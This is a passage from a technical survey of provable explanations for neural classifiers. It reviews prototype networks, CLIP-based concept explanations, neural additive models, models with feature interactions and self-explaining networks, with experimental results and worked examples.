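| ProtoPNet, pairs with triangle inequality | 5,273, 60 s | 7,869, 106 s | 1,950, 214 s |
| ProtoPNet, pairs with spheres | 675, 12 s | 733, 3 s | 1,349, 41 min |
| PIP-Net, highest activations | 135, 1.2 s | 131, 1.6 s | 18, 1.0 s |
| Gaussian prototypes, pairs with spheres | 931, 157 s | 1,126, 142 s | timeout |

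PIP-Net also permits a shortcut, because its weights are never negative and most are zero. Fixing every prototype with a positive weight for the predicted class determines that class's score exactly, so the search only has to bound the scores of the other classes. This reduced the average to 103 activations on flowers and 30 on cats and dogs, and took less than a tenth of a second.

In the original experiments, images needed more than ten activations on average on every dataset except MNIST. These averages don't quite establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading. Correctly classified photographs of cars needed 12.3 activations on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them.

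They also acknowledge that explanations with thousands of items are arguably too large for people to interpret. They describe this size as both a key finding about prototype networks and a current limitation of their approach. Loose bounds must account for part of the size, because replacing the triangle inequality with spheres on the same flower network cut the average from 5,273 pairs to 675.

### Named concepts

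Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace unnamed prototypes with named concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest". They split a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a single vector called an embedding, and a head, which assigns a class to the embedding. Each concept is a direction in the embedding space. To find it, they use CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and average its vectors for several captions that mention the concept. A linear map then translates between CLIP's vectors and the classifier's.

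Fixing a concept means leaving it in the embedding. A free concept may stay or be *erased*, which means adjusting the embedding until the concept's measured strength is zero. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, when fixed, preserves the class no matter which of the other concepts the user erases. For some photographs of ships, fixing {harbour} was enough to preserve the class.

If an explanation fixes 2 of 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁸ ways to keep or erase the rest. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original class to another. One run with every free concept erased is then enough. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it. Without it, the check is only a masking test on concepts. The corresponding assumption about pixels can fail, as it did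 when the classifier briefly labeled the photograph of a ladybug as a newt.

The experiments tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and a limit of ten hours per run. The searches often found hundreds of sufficient sets of concepts per image, and an average of over 10,000 for satellite pictures of lakes that VGG19 misclassified as pasture. Many of these sets recur across images. In most of the image groups, ten or fewer sets were enough for every image to have at least one that applied to it, and sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to the most images.

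The results also depend on how the concepts are erased. Canizales and colleagues compared three erasure procedures. With one, they found no sufficient sets in any of the four main tests. Another often changed VGG19's decision even when it erased nothing, so they left it out for that network.

The names given to the features may be the least reliable part of these explanations. The most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's decisions included {fairy} and {coal} for pictures of cropland, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} for ships. Either the classifier relies on strange correlations, or the direction labelled "fairy" represents something else. Canizales and colleagues raise a similar possibility for VGG19, whose implausible explanations may come from the linear map rather than the network. Even a full proof that "fairy" is sufficient would apply to a direction in the embedding, which the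 word could misdescribe.

### Networks that add up one function per feature

The alternative is to keep the original features and simplify the network. A *neural additive model* has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

With two classes, the prediction is positive if F(x) is at least 0. Each fᵢ can have almost any shape, so the model can express much more than a perceptron. But no feature affects another's contribution, so each feature's worst value still doesn't depend on the others. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses this independence to find minimum explanations.

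The method ranks features by worst-case loss, which is how far fᵢ can fall below its current output as the feature varies over its allowed range. Suppose β₀ is −1 and there are four features.

| Feature | Current output | Lowest output | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | −1.3 | 2.6 |

The score is 4.0 − 1 = 3.0, so freeing features may lower it by at most 3.0 in total. Freeing features 1 and 3, which have the smallest losses, lowers it by 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. Freeing feature 2 as well would bring the total to 3.7, so the explanation is {2, 4}. No single feature is sufficient, because freeing any three features lowers the score by at least 3.7. Deletion search in a poor order would free feature 4 first, after which it could free no others, and return {1, 2, 3}.

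Each fᵢ is itself a network, so finding its lowest output requires a verifier. The algorithm starts with a range that contains the lowest output, checks whether fᵢ can fall below the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the lowest output. It can stop once the ranges for different features' losses no longer overlap, because only their order matters. Each query involves only a small network with one input, and the queries can run in parallel. A binary search through the ranking then finds how many features can be free. This takes about log₂ n queries on the whole model for n features, or about ten for 784 features.

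Ranking can take longer when two losses are nearly equal, but the total number of queries grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description. For an ordinary network, it can grow exponentially. Each query can still be slow in the worst case.

The experiments used three tabular datasets. On a breast cancer dataset, minimum explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, compared with 16.3 features and 637 seconds for deletion search in order of sensitivity. On HELOC, a credit-scoring dataset, they were also smaller (5.6 features against 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds against 250). Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on HELOC to 7 seconds, but only 25% of the resulting explanations were sufficient. Sampling can miss dips in a function, even one with a single variable.

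This approach suits images poorly because an additive model scores each pixel separately, so it cannot detect that two neighbouring pixels form an edge. Having ten digit classes would also complicate the ranking of pixels, because a pixel's loss would differ between rival classes, as the capacities do in FAME.

### When features interact

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow each component of the sum to depend on several features. The *order* of such a model is the largest number of features in any one component. The three-pixel network has order 2 because its components are x₁ and ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1).

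They prove that, for some constant order, deciding whether there is a sufficient explanation of at most a given size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted ReLU networks. Components that share a feature must agree on its value, so adding up their separate worst cases no longer gives the true worst case. The theorem does not show that pairs of features are enough for Σ₂ᵖ-hardness, but pairs are enough to make the sufficiency check hard, since the maximum-cut network from earlier is a sum of terms |xᵢ − xⱼ|, each with two pixels.

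Refaeli and colleagues identify two ways around this result. One is to require *strong sufficiency*, a stricter condition under which the class must stay the same even if the free features take different values in different components. Suppose two components share the free feature x₂. When x₂ is 0, their outputs are −2 and 3, and when x₂ is 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is 1 in both cases, so the class is always positive and the fixed features are sufficient. But they are not strongly sufficient, because if x₂ could differ between the components, both could output −2, for a total of −4.

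Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, and the worst-case losses of the components can again be added. The algorithm bounds the loss for each component and each subset of its features, then uses a MILP solver to choose the smallest set of fixed features whose total loss stays within the score. It solves this problem once with the lower bounds and once with the upper bounds, and stops if the two answers have the same size. Otherwise, it tightens the bounds and repeats. The number of rounds is at most linear in the size of the model, but each round still involves NP-hard problems.

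The method finds the smallest strongly sufficient set, but deletion search can find a smaller set that is sufficient without being strongly sufficient. On nine tabular datasets with models of order 2, the method was faster than deletion search on eight but gave the smallest explanations on only four.

The other tractable case keeps ordinary sufficiency but requires sparse interactions. Refaeli and colleagues group features that appear in the same component, then merge groups that share a feature. If every group is small, they can treat each one as a single component. Because no two groups share a feature, strong and ordinary sufficiency are equivalent, and the algorithm finds a true minimum explanation.

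In the three-pixel network, the groups are {1} and {2, 3}. For the image (1, 1, 1), the score is 1.5, and freeing pixel 1 can lower it by 1. Freeing pixel 2, pixel 3 or both can also lower it by 1 but no more, because the ReLU's output can only fall from 1 to 0. Freeing pixel 1 with either of them can lower the score by 2, so the minimum explanation is {1}. Ranking single pixels would again leave all three tied.

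With sparse models, explanations were smaller than those from deletion search on all nine datasets. On HELOC, they averaged 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of deletion search, and took 12 minutes instead of about 50. The method was the fastest on seven datasets. On a bike-sharing dataset, raising the order from 2 to 4 increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but it also increased the size of the largest groups from four features to six and made it much harder for the algorithm to finish.

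An image classifier would rarely meet the sparsity condition. Convolutions combine each pixel with its neighbours, so the groups would merge until one covered the whole image. For ordinary networks, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting the important interactions and fitting a sparse additive model to them. In their tests, the new model's accuracy stayed close to the original network's. However, the proof applies only to the new model, which may reach the same decision for different reasons.

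### Networks trained to select their own pixels

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues keep ordinary image classifiers but train them differently. A second output gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The pixels with a value of at least 0.5 form the explanation, so finding it requires no search.

During training, each image passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a class and a set of pixels that serves as the explanation. The second keeps those pixels and changes the others. Training penalises a wrong class in the first pass, a different class in the second, and a large explanation. If the explanation is meant to hold within a distance ε, an adversarial attack changes the unselected pixels in the direction most likely to change the class. The other versions of the method set the unselected pixels to zero or to random values.

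This training encourages sufficiency but does not prove it. Bassan and colleagues measured how often the explanations preserved the classification of test images under attacks on the unselected pixels at ε = 0.12.

| Dataset and network | Pixels selected | Explanations that kept the class | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
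| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

On ImageNet, the attack found counterexamples for about 19% of the explanations. The true share of insufficient explanations may be higher, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

An ImageNet explanation took about 0.0001 seconds, compared with 262 seconds for the backward selection method of Carter and colleagues on a normally trained network. That method selected even fewer pixels (0.15%), but only 77% of its explanations survived the attack. Training takes at least twice the usual computation because of the second pass.

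The explanations may be small partly because training on attacked images tends to make a network robust, so even the empty set may often be sufficient. The 11 or so pixels selected in an MNIST digit may therefore contribute little to keeping the class stable.

A verifier could check each finished explanation with a single query instead of one per pixel. If the query succeeded, it would prove that the explanation is sufficient, which training alone does not guarantee. Proving that none of the explanation's pixels is superfluous would still require a counterexample for each.
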